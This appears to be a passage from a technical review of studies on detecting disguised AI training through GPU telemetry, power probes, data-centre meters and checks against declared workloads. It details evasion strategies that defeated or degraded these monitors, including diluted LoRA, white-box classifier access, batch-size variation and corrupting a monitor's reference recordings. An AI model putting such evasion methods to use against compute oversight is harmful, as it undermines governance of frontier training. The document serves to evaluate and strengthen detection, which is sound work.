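On each turn, the evader found at least one new strategy that got past the existing classifier fairly often. The held-out results improved steadily over the first four rounds, as the classifier accumulated examples of different tricks. They stopped improving when the evader could see how the classifier worked.

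Outside the white-box round, the classifier's detection rate was below 90% for three strategies when they were held out. It caught 59% of training that kept the chip only lightly loaded, 80% of training in which a controller continually adjusted the load, and 87% of training diluted with inference. Light loading and dilution slow training almost by definition, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure by how much. They argue that dilution and idle time would be uneconomic at frontier scale. That is partly right, since a 90-day run takes 900 days if training gets only a tenth of a cluster's time. But a company that was going to serve all that inference to paying users anyway would lose much less.

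### Why 100% is the less useful figure

The classifier scored perfectly on the disguises it had trained on, which shows that each one still leaves some pattern in the telemetry. If the classifier had missed a disguise even after training on examples of it, the provider would need different sensors.

But the defender in the experiment received a full set of labelled examples after every round. A real provider gets an example only if it catches a customer, a customer confesses, or a researcher invents the same strategy first. When it misses a run, it generally doesn't find out. It may also record the run as genuine inference, and retraining on that mislabelled example could make the classifier worse.

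The held-out results are therefore a better guide. The classifier detected an average of 95.2% of the training across the 18 families outside the white-box round, or 92.2% with the two white-box families included. The 98.2% headline accuracy is a different measurement, which Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cited as the average over held-out strategies.

Rahman and Tajdari cause some of the confusion about the 98.2% by presenting it as a baseline without evasion. It covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, and only 983 runs involved no evasion, so at least 413 of the runs behind the figure must have been disguised training. The test never split the windows from one run between training and test data, but it did split runs that used the same strategy. The classifier had therefore usually trained on other runs with the same disguise as the one it was tested on. The 98.2% measures how well it recognises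 familiar kinds of work, including familiar evasion.

Even the held-out averages slightly overstate how well detection would work, because they give each family equal weight, whereas a customer with something to hide would look for the strategy that works best. If that customer can test strategies beforehand, the 59% result matters more than the 95%.

The four multi-GPU families look like two pairs of close variants, so when Rahman and Tajdari held one out, the other member of its pair usually stayed in the training data. The previous round's classifier, which was trained without any multi-GPU evasion, detected between 71% and 100% of it. The lower end of that range may be a better estimate than 99.6% of the detection rate for a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

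### When the evader knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari describe white-box evasion as "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. With access to the fourth-round classifier, the evader could plan training around what it missed, and the most successful strategy escaped detection 94% of the time. After the update, the classifier detected 87% of white-box full fine-tuning (further training that changes all of a model's parameters) when that family was held out. It detected 43% of white-box LoRA diluted with inference.

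The evader had studied the fourth-round classifier, but Rahman and Tajdari got those two percentages by scoring the strategies against a newer one that the evader had never seen. An evader who could also study the newer classifier might do better, so the figure could fall below 43%. The range of 6% to 100% against the existing classifier is closer to what a provider would face if a customer had an up-to-date copy.

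How likely an evader is to have white-box access to the classifier depends on who is monitoring whom. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such access should be the normal assumption. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier before relying on it, so neither would have to steal it. The reply suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the timing of each measurement secret.

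A commercial provider is better placed, because it can keep its classifier private and change it unannounced. But it shouldn't rely on this too heavily. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and the code for their workloads, including the evasion code, hoping that others will attack the classifier and help improve it. A provider that used the published version would give every customer white-box access. If it trained its own on similar data, customers could still use the published one to practice evading it.

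### The weakest case is not a frontier run

The 43%, the most quoted weakness in the study, concerns LoRA, a kind of training very unlike building a frontier model. LoRA starts from a finished model and freezes its parameters. For each d × d parameter matrix, it trains two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, and adds their product to the original. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, LoRA trains 2dr ≈ 262,000 parameters, which is 1/256 of the d² ≈ 67 million that full fine-tuning would train.

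LoRA removes much of the signal that a classifier uses to detect training. The optimizer has far fewer parameters to update, so the distinctive pause at the end of each step almost disappears. The backward pass also takes less computation, because the chip no longer needs gradients for the frozen parameters. A LoRA step therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, instead of three times. Mixing the training with real inference hides most of the remaining signal.

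Someone building a frontier model from scratch can't rely on LoRA like this, because there is no finished model to adapt. They also couldn't train the model on one GPU. The example run in the first section used 32,000 H100s for about 90 days. A single H100 working at the same rate would need nearly 8,000 years for the same computation, before any dilution.

LoRA would matter much more under a rule that banned all training on certain chips or tried to stop people from modifying a dangerous model, because the jobs such a rule targets can be small. For the compute thresholds now in law, the 87% figure for white-box full fine-tuning is more relevant, and it would be even more relevant if it came from a job on many chips.

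### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier won most of the rounds. They conclude that defenders are "structurally favored" because they think the physics of training creates a problem for evaders that clever techniques can't solve.

Their main argument is that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. As the previous section explained, a provider can use this difference only if it knows how much text the customer processed.

 

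Even with that information, the provider would have to allow for variation in energy per operation. When Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100, an older data-centre GPU, it used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation in a single number format, depending mainly on the values it was multiplying. Changing the format had a much larger effect, about 13-fold. A customer doing real training can't choose its numbers freely, but these variations are large enough to obscure a threefold gap. The proposed classifier's second stage, which separates training from inference, ignores absolute power levels and relies mainly on the rhythm of training.

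The multi-GPU results are better evidence because they come from the part of the study that most resembles frontier training. On servers with up to eight data-centre GPUs, the updated classifier detected every held-out strategy at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the chips having to exchange gradients and parameters, which gives the evader more activity to disguise. They say the classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic, but that isn't one of the nine readings, so the classifier must have picked it up indirectly, perhaps from its effect on power draw or on how busy the chips were. A provider that measured the traffic directly would probably do better.

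Adding other measurements should generally help. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the parts of the desktop computer other than the GPU used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. They used 180 to 230 watts during several evasion strategies, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry doesn't include this power use. Rahman and Tajdari reasonably treat their results as a minimum for what a provider with more sensors could achieve.

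The first objection is scale. The experiments used eight GPUs in one server, not the tens of thousands in a data centre, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Bigger jobs may well be easier to recognise, because so many chips have to stay in step. But they also communicate over different networks and run less smoothly than a five-minute experiment. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that overheating GPUs, congested links and other faults can cut a cluster's speed by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A classifier trained on short, smooth runs would have to cope with these disruptions even if customers weren't hiding anything.

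The same two researchers designed both the attacks and the detection methods. They had good reason to make the attacks strong, and the low scores against existing classifiers suggest that they did. But they wrote all the strategies in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI, and didn't test low-level GPU code, which would give an evader finer control over what the chip does. Their sample of permitted work also left out servers answering many users at once, which a large share of a cloud provider's AI customers run. That omission matters for false alarms and also for detection, since this is the kind of work an evader would most want to imitate.

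The order of play also favoured the defender, because each round ended with the classifier's turn, after it had received examples of everything the evader had just done. If the rounds had ended on the evader's turn, the result would have been that some new strategy always got through. In practice, neither side is guaranteed the last move. The provider has a real advantage because it can update its classifier at any time without warning, while a customer needs to stay hidden for months. But the customer can choose when to start and can test its disguise on small jobs that nobody would bother to investigate.

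Every detection rate in the study assumes that the readings have not been falsified, so the provider needs one of the protected routes to the chip described in the previous section.

The multi-GPU results make it plausible that a frontier run is much harder to disguise than a small one, but they don't prove it, because none of the multi-GPU evaders had white-box access. The obvious next experiment is to let someone else study the current classifier and then try to hide full training across several servers.

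## Can power meters outside the chips catch disguised training?

The results in the previous section hold only if nobody has falsified the telemetry. A power meter outside the chip avoids that problem, so an evader has to change the work the chips do. But the meter records only one quantity, while the telemetry classifier used nine.

Researchers have tried this both close to the chip and far from it. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published results from a probe that took ten million readings a second on a single GPU's power cables. In October, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter that took 20 readings a second on the power supply of a whole data centre.

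### A probe on one GPU

The GPU was an H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory. The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. It records fluctuations in the GPU's power draw but not the steady part.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three ordinary kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU works through several small batches before each update. They made ten five-second recordings of each model on each task, and ten of each of 25 non-AI workloads, for a total of 930 traces of genuine work. They also recorded every model ten times under each of four evasion strategies, which added 680 traces.

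Their classifier is a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 statistics, most of which describe how the fluctuations are distributed over different frequencies. On models left out of its training data, it correctly sorted 97% of the genuine traces into training, inference and non-AI work. (Labelling everything as training would have been right 55% of the time.)

Accuracy was still 95% with about 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million, because nearly all the useful signal lies at low frequencies. A provider could therefore use a much simpler instrument, although it would still have to be far faster than an ordinary power meter.

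### What it costs to hide from the probe

One strategy broke up the optimizer update and spread the pieces among inference passes. Another throttled the training. The other two mixed decoy inference into full fine-tuning or LoRA. The table compares a classifier trained only on genuine work with one also trained on the three strategies not being tested.

| Strategy | Detected, trained on genuine work only | Detected, strategy held out | Training throughput lost |
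|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluted full fine-tuning | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide where the results varied a lot between models. The throughput losses come from four of the models.

Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to catch. Its optimizer update is so brief that it barely affects statistics computed over five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update directly, by measuring the deepest dip in the current:

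dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ typical level)

A steady trace scores close to zero, and the diluted LoRA traces typically scored about 0.68. An idle GPU can also produce a dip, so the rule checks that low frequencies dominate during the dip, as they do in an optimizer update. Adding the rule raised the held-out detection rate to at least 98%.

That figure is slightly optimistic, because the researchers designed the rule for the strategy that was evading detection and set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

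They suggest that the probe makes evasion substantially harder than telemetry does. This may be right, but the comparison is uneven because Rahman and Tajdari's 43% came from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, an advantage nobody in the probe study had.

Losing 28 to 69% of throughput would stretch a 90-day run to between 125 and 293 days, still within the roughly 18 months that Seferis and Fist think developers would accept. So the slowdown alone wouldn't rule out these strategies. But LoRA doesn't suit a frontier run, and the probe caught the other three strategies at least 99% of the time.

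All of this comes from one GPU. The inference traces cover only prompt processing, not token-by-token generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot service does. Every training trace includes at least one complete optimizer update, so if a step on a large cluster takes longer than five seconds, the probe will have to record for longer.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A power meter at the edge of a data centre can't measure what happens inside each GPU, and the total power draw isn't much help either. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, looks much like the load of several hundred other data centres. The remaining clue is the rhythm of synchronous training in the power draw.

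Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated readings. In each test, one large training run or one large inference service made up 90% of the computing load, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest.

The obvious method is to measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency and look for a sharp peak. This works if every training step takes the same time, but in a real cluster, overheating chips and congested links make step times drift.

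The study's main fixed-frequency test analyses 51-second stretches, so it can separate frequencies about 0.02 hertz (cycles per second) apart. If the pace of training drifts by 0.1 hertz, the signal spreads over several of those frequencies and none stands out. The test detected 98% of runs with a steady pace, but 59% when the typical drift was 0.1 hertz and 23% when it was 0.4 hertz. A second test, which works only if the cycles stay precisely in time for five minutes, detected almost nothing even without drift.

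The researchers' tracker instead follows the rhythm as it moves. They borrowed the technique from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. Divide each result by the median for that frame and take the logarithm. This gives the contrast, which is high only where one frequency stands out from the others.
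4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the total contrast is as high as possible, with a penalty for jumping from one frequency to another.

The score for the best path is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where k_j is the position of the chosen frequency among the 23 in frame j, and L(k_j, j) is the contrast there. The second sum subtracts one for every position the path moves between frames. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the computer needn't try them all. For each frequency in a new frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there. This shortcut is called the Viterbi algorithm.

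A training run whose frequency drifts still scores highly because the path can bend to follow it. Inference produces fluctuations at many frequencies, and no smooth path stays on the strong ones for long. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker found every undisguised training run at drifts of up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested.

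### How good does the meter have to be?

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Longer averaging hides the rhythm. If a cycle lasts one second and each reading is the average of the past second, every reading covers the full high-power and low-power phases, so all the readings are the same. In the simulation, averaging over one second cut the detection rate to 32%, and taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

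The meter must take at least two readings a second. At that rate, the tracker detects any rhythm faster than one cycle a second at a false, slower frequency. A meter that filters out these false signals would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

Most meters already in place don't save readings this often. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks at how to find hidden AI clusters from the electricity grid. Parshall explains that an ordinary commercial meter samples the current thousands of times a second but usually stores only a 15-minute average.

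### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues assume the evader knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tried eight strategies at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings.

The detector caught every window when the evader shifted the boundaries between steps, moved the pace towards the edge of the monitored range, softened the changes in power, raised power during the low phase, or mixed other jobs in with the run. Deliberately varying the pace hid at most 3% of windows. Random pauses between steps hid up to 24%, but made training take 159% longer, a 61% loss of throughput. Adding more idle time hid fewer windows.

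The most effective strategy was to vary the amount of work in each step, which makes the rhythm less regular while keeping the chips busy. One version hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%, with little or no loss of throughput.

The cost appears in how well the model learns. More work in a step means a larger batch of data before the next update, and larger batches bring diminishing returns. In the formula that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update on a batch of size B achieves

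B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow. B_noise, which differs from one training run to another, is the batch size at which an update achieves half of that progress. Two updates with batches of that size therefore make one unit of progress between them. Combining the same data into a single batch gives only two-thirds of a unit. A run that mixes large and small batches wastes data in this way.

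To measure the waste, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The version that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% more after the researchers tuned its training settings.

The more effective disguise also added less training time, which suggests that a longer search might find one that adds even less. With a 93% increase, a 90-day run would take 174 days, a delay that some evaders would accept. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar at frontier scale. For the first version, the formula predicted an increase of 53 to 184% over the range of B_noise that the researchers considered, and the measured increase exceeded 184%.

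### Watching for a whole day

A frontier run lasts for months, so an evader has to stay hidden in thousands of windows. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows with a running test. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows of permitted work and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

1 / (2√p)

and the monitor raises an alarm when the product of all the factors so far exceeds 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row at the start are enough. An unremarkable window, with p = 0.5, contributes 0.7 and so reduces the total.

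If the windows are independent, this keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a permitted job below 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

Within six hours, it had caught all 200 runs that used the first version of the work-varying strategy. Of 200 runs using the second version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have caught most of the others, because in 25 of them the evidence didn't build up over time.

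Whether one of these runs escaped detection depended heavily on its pace, which the simulation set at random. An operator who knows how the detector works could choose a pace to avoid it, and so would probably escape more often than the 13% rate in the simulation.

### How close is the simulation to a real data centre?

The simulated training follows a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They took its parameters from published measurements, including that computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle. They could confirm only that the results broadly resemble public power traces, because companies don't share facility-scale measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part of the simulation and haven't checked it against real measurements, so the false-alarm rate is one of their least certain results.

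Real training might be easier to see than the simulated training because its power could swing more. The simulated power falls by about 30% between the two phases. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might drop from 35 megawatts to 7, a fall of 80%.

The timing of power swings in real training is a bigger problem, because much of it may fall outside the range that the tracker searches. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA report that power can swing more than once a second or once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) describes a measured trace with one cycle about every 20 seconds. In the real training jobs that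 Parshall used, the power pattern repeated every 10 to 16 seconds.

The tracker can search for slower rhythms if it uses longer frames. For a rhythm that repeats every 20 seconds, it would need a recording of about 100 minutes, instead of five, to cover the same number of cycles. That delay hardly matters when a run lasts for months.

Asynchronous training is harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an asynchronous run and used it to test three classifiers that relied on more than the tracker's score. Two caught roughly half of the traces, and the third caught all of them. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods can make training less accurate or slower to converge, which may limit their appeal.

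A developer could also divide the chips into groups that each train synchronously and exchange results only occasionally. Each group's power draw should then have its own rhythm, but Parshall points out that nobody has published power measurements of such a run.

### Smoothing the load

Data centres have a reason other than evasion to remove the rhythm from their power use. The power swings of a large training run can strain generators and destabilise the grid, so utilities may limit them. Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. Software can fill the low-power phases with useless calculations, some newer GPUs can keep their own power above a set minimum, and energy storage in the rack can charge during low-power phases and discharge during high-power ones.

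Partial smoothing does little to defeat the tracker. In the simulation, a filter that removed half the swing had almost no effect, but removing 90% or more near the middle of the monitored range cut detection to between 45% and 63%. The built-in smoothing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips still leaves swings of at least 20% of a chip's rated power. A large enough energy store, however, could flatten the load completely without slowing the training. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this, but they accept that it would erase the rhythm.

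Smoothing is already in use. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks with built-in energy storage, and Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software the company uses on training jobs in its cloud. An honest provider could therefore be hiding evidence of training from its own meters. To avoid this, it can put the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to be there too.

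A customer can't install a battery but could run smoothing software. The software that Choukse and colleagues built reduced throughput by less than 5%, far less than most of the disguises above. Raising the low phase in the simulation never hid a window from the tracker, but nobody has tried the tracker on a real cluster running such software. This gap is important because the software, if it worked, would hide training with little loss of throughput. Parshall expects the software to leave traces, such as higher energy use and a very short drop in power at each step, which a fast meter might pick up.

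### Other work with a steady rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating pattern of power use, which work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program that repeats a cycle and an inference service whose requests arrive periodically. Three classifiers, each set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary inference, labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

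Hardware can cause the same confusion. The researchers found that a single A100's power controller produced a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever its load varied. They suggest keeping a list of such patterns for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. But an operator who saw the list could time its training to match one of the patterns.

If two jobs produce identical power traces at a facility meter, no classifier can tell them apart from those traces. A faster probe closer to the chip may be able to distinguish them, because it picks up detail that the meter misses, such as the optimizer update. A provider could use slow meters to find suspicious clusters, then put probes on a few of their GPUs. In a synchronous run all the chips do much the same thing, so a small sample might be enough.

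### When the provider is honest and the customer is not

In both studies, the data centre's operator hides the training. An honest cloud provider facing a dishonest customer is in a stronger position, because it can put meters wherever they are most useful and the customer can't rewire the power supply or add energy storage to defeat them.

The customer can still use every disguise that works through software, including all four strategies tested against the probe and the one that did best against the tracker. The detection rates for these strategies should carry over fairly well. In the later study with the same kind of probe, Kimpson gives the evader almost exactly a cloud customer's powers, with full control of the GPU's software but no way to touch the probe.

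The false-alarm rates are less likely to carry over, partly because a meter for a whole data centre combines the power use of many customers. If 25 equally large jobs share a meter, the fluctuations of 24 of them partly cancel, but their total is still about five times (√24) as large as the fluctuations of the remaining job. A steady rhythm might still stand out because it is concentrated at one frequency, but the meter wouldn't show which customer it came from.

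Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, studied how to catch people misusing a research supercomputer, for instance to mine cryptocurrency, which is close to the honest provider's problem. They tried to recognise 12 scientific programs using one sensor on a rack of 36 machines. They identified most of the programs well when only one was running. When several ran at once, results varied by program, though the best were still very good. The machines had no GPUs, and the researchers didn't consider users who try to avoid detection.

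Parshall tested roughly how large a job has to be to show up on a shared meter by adding the power traces of real training jobs to recordings from meters on two research campuses. The tests are described in an appendix that Parshall says is AI-written. On a meter carrying about five megawatts, a fine-tuning job spread evenly over the three wires of the supply had to make up roughly a twentieth of the load before the detector found it in 80% of hours. A frontier run would normally make up a far larger share. But the rest of the load in these tests came from campus buildings, and other customers' training would be much harder to tell apart from the hidden run.

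Meters on individual racks would largely solve this, because the provider knows which customer is using each rack. It could also check which racks' power use rises and falls together. If thousands of racks do, they are probably working on one model, even if the customer rented them under several names. Neither study tested this, and the meters' clocks would have to agree to within a fraction of a second. The provider would also have to rule out coincidences, because Parshall found that unrelated loads on neighbouring campus meters changed at the same moment about twice as often as chance would predict.

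The background can also change over time. When Parshall set alarm thresholds from one week's readings, later weeks usually produced close to the intended number of false alarms, but a few combinations of meter and season produced 7 to 13 times as many. A provider whose customers come and go would have to recalibrate often and would need periods without hidden training to do so.

Most importantly, the provider has to estimate how big each run is as well as find its rhythm, because many cloud customers train models lawfully. Rack meters could supply two of the quantities in the FLOP formula from the first section: the number of chips working in step and how long they ran. The provider would have to assume a figure for how efficiently the customer used those chips, since energy use puts only weak limits on the number of operations.

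## Does checking work against the customer's declaration close the gap?

The classifiers in the last two sections learned what training looks like and searched for it. A signature check instead starts from the customer's declaration of what its chips will do. The provider records the readings this work produces, and a monitor flags any later readings that don't match. The monitor doesn't have to recognise training, so it doesn't need examples of disguised training, which providers rarely get.

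Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described this kind of check for countries that don't trust each other. They expected an ordinary classifier to struggle, partly because inspectors would have trained it on their own chips and models, which might differ from those of the country they were monitoring. A capable opponent could also adjust its training until the classifier misclassified it, perhaps without giving up much. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing the training to match inference would make it take twice as long, which a government might accept.

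A signature check makes evasion harder because hidden training has to look like one particular job, such as a named model answering questions on a known number of chips. But inspectors need temporary access to the operator's code to confirm that the chip is doing the declared work while they record its signature. They need access again whenever the operator introduces a new type of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time and have limited contact with their own country.

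*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors make the recordings on their own hardware. The operator then can't interfere with the recording, but signatures recorded on the inspectors' chips must also apply to the operator's chips.

### A test on one chip

Kimpson published a test of the signature check in November 2026, having found no earlier test that used measurements from outside the chip. Kimpson used the same kind of current probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, clamped it to the power supply of a single H200, and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. The declaration covered reading prompts (prefill), generating text (decode) and sitting idle.

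The monitor divides the current into five-second windows and computes 25 statistics for each. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to 680 windows of declared work. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random statistics. An unusual window tends to end up on its own after a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate recording of decode and idle.

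The hidden training came in five groups. In one, training and inference alternated on the chip, and in another they ran side by side, with training using the capacity inference left spare. Two more disturbed the timing of the training steps, and the last lowered the chip's power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every group, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

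Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings, raising an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. That day included 188 episodes of training during declared inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor caught them all. Its median detection delay was three seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began with an alarm already on, probably from the previous episode.

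The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for less than half an hour and processed no prompts. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but that test was too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even at the idle rate of about one every eight hours, monitoring 32,000 chips would produce nearly 4,000 false alarms an hour. The provider would have to wait until many chips triggered alarms at the same time, as they should in a synchronous training run.

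The signature check also did only slightly better than a classifier built from the same declared work plus examples of training. That classifier caught all 188 episodes too, and its worst result was 76% on one run with disturbed timing. A classifier that Kimpson built from other recordings on the same chip, without the declared work, caught 0.6% of the hardest side-by-side run and flagged every window of prompt reading as training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having good recordings of the permitted work, which either design can use.

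Nobody in the experiment was trying to beat this particular detector. The hidden run that most resembled declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629, so an evader who knew the threshold would need to lower the score only slightly. Kimpson also left out LoRA diluted with inference, the hardest case in both earlier classifier studies. The model had 168 million parameters and fitted on one chip, so the test is weak evidence of how a cluster of thousands of chips would look.

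### Loud and silent failure

The check depends on its reference, which consists of the recordings used to train the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson spoiled each part in turn and found that the check could fail in two ways. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the inspector knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and gives no sign of trouble.

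Leaving a declared activity out of the reference causes a failure that is easy to notice. This could happen without cheating, for example if inspectors recorded a chip generating text but forgot to record it idle. In that case, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which made it useless.

Kimpson then added idle recordings to the set used to choose the threshold, but still didn't train the forest on them. The forest gave these recordings high anomaly scores because they were unlike its training data, so the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786 to avoid flagging them. At that threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so there was no visible sign that it was failing.

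An operator could cause the same damage on purpose by training while the inspectors record. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute threshold recording completely hid the hardest side-by-side run. About four minutes of training, added to the roughly one hour of data that the forest learned from, hid ordinary full fine-tuning.

Kimpson proposes occasionally running known training to check whether the monitor flags it. One such test would expose the monitor that the idle recordings had made ineffective, since it flagged only 0.17% of known training. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recording would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training even though it missed the side-by-side run entirely. The monitor that had learned from four minutes of training would have failed a test with full fine-tuning but passed one with LoRA, which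 it still caught every time.

A useful test of the monitor therefore has to use disguised training that looks as much like the declared work as a customer's hidden training would. Inspectors still have to invent disguises, even if only to test their monitor, and they can't test it against one they haven't thought of.

It would be better to make sure the reference is genuine. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. Someone has to watch the reference recordings being made on more than one day. In a rougher check, a reference taken from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that run.

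*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Heim and colleagues' judgement that detailed verification of a workload isn't yet possible without direct access to the customer's code or data. This is the information customers most want to keep private. Confidential computing may eventually allow detailed verification without that access.

### Could cloud customers keep to a declaration?

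A treaty can require operators to declare everything they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such declarations among its verification methods and requires operators to switch off chips if the available methods can't provide enough assurance. A cloud provider could require declarations in its contracts, but it would lose customers if it switched off their chips whenever they tried something new.

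Some customers' declarations would be short. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run inference for a fairly small number of popular models. A company that rents a frontier-scale cluster to serve two or three finished models could let the provider record each one, and might be willing to do so again when it releases another.

Other services run a much wider variety of models. *OpenTela* (2026) describes a service for researchers that ran 142 models over 22 months, and Alibaba Cloud offers more than 200 on its model platform. Kimpson's recordings lasted about 14 minutes each, so making two for each of 142 models, one while it processes prompts and one while it generates text, would take a manageable amount of time, less than three days for each type of chip.

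Combinations of models sharing a GPU are a bigger difficulty. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba says new pooling system cut Nvidia GPU use by 82 percent*, Alibaba has a system that lets one GPU serve several models and switch between them from one token to the next. With 142 models there are about 10,000 possible pairs, before counting larger groups or changes in how much work each model gets. A broader reference probably also includes more permitted work that hidden training could resemble. Kimpson didn't test how well the check works as the declaration grows.

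Customers' needs can also change faster than anyone could update a declaration. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 GPUs where research groups have fixed monthly quotas but need GPUs in bursts of hours or minutes. Customers could declare each job as they submit it, but a provider couldn't witness a new recording every time.

One way to cope with variety is to record small pieces of work instead of whole jobs. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) did this in *ShadowScope* to detect attacks on GPU programs. They found that recordings of whole programs were unreliable because inputs, scheduling and other jobs on the chip alter the readings. So they divided programs into short segments, checked each against its own recording and added markers to the code to show where each began. In controlled tests, this caught up to 100% of attacks, with false-alarm rates as low as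 zero. But the method protects a legitimate program from an outside attacker, whereas a customer hiding training would control the markers and could mislabel the segments.

Cloud customers who lawfully train models pose the most serious problem. If a customer declares fine-tuning, the provider has to include it in the reference. In Kimpson's corruption test, including four minutes of training in the forest's examples made other full fine-tuning look normal. The check might still confirm that a chip was doing the declared kind of training, but it couldn't easily distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one. The check therefore suits customers who promise not to train at all.

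An alarm shows that work was undeclared, but not whether it was AI training. Non-AI programs kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed every training step but discarded the updates, leaving the model unchanged. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a mismatch could come from cheating or a technical error, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on how to investigate. A cloud provider would need a similar procedure for alarms caused by customers merely updating their software.

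### Why energy doesn't reveal the amount of computation

A signature check identifies the kind of work that ran but doesn't measure the amount of computation, which the legal thresholds are based on. A power meter alone can't establish that amount, because the operator can change how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computation an operator could hide while keeping the energy total consistent with the declaration. They assumed that the meter was accurate and that the declared work ran, which someone would have to confirm separately, for instance by recomputation.

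Suppose the operator declares D operations. The energy the chip uses is

E = e·D + E₀

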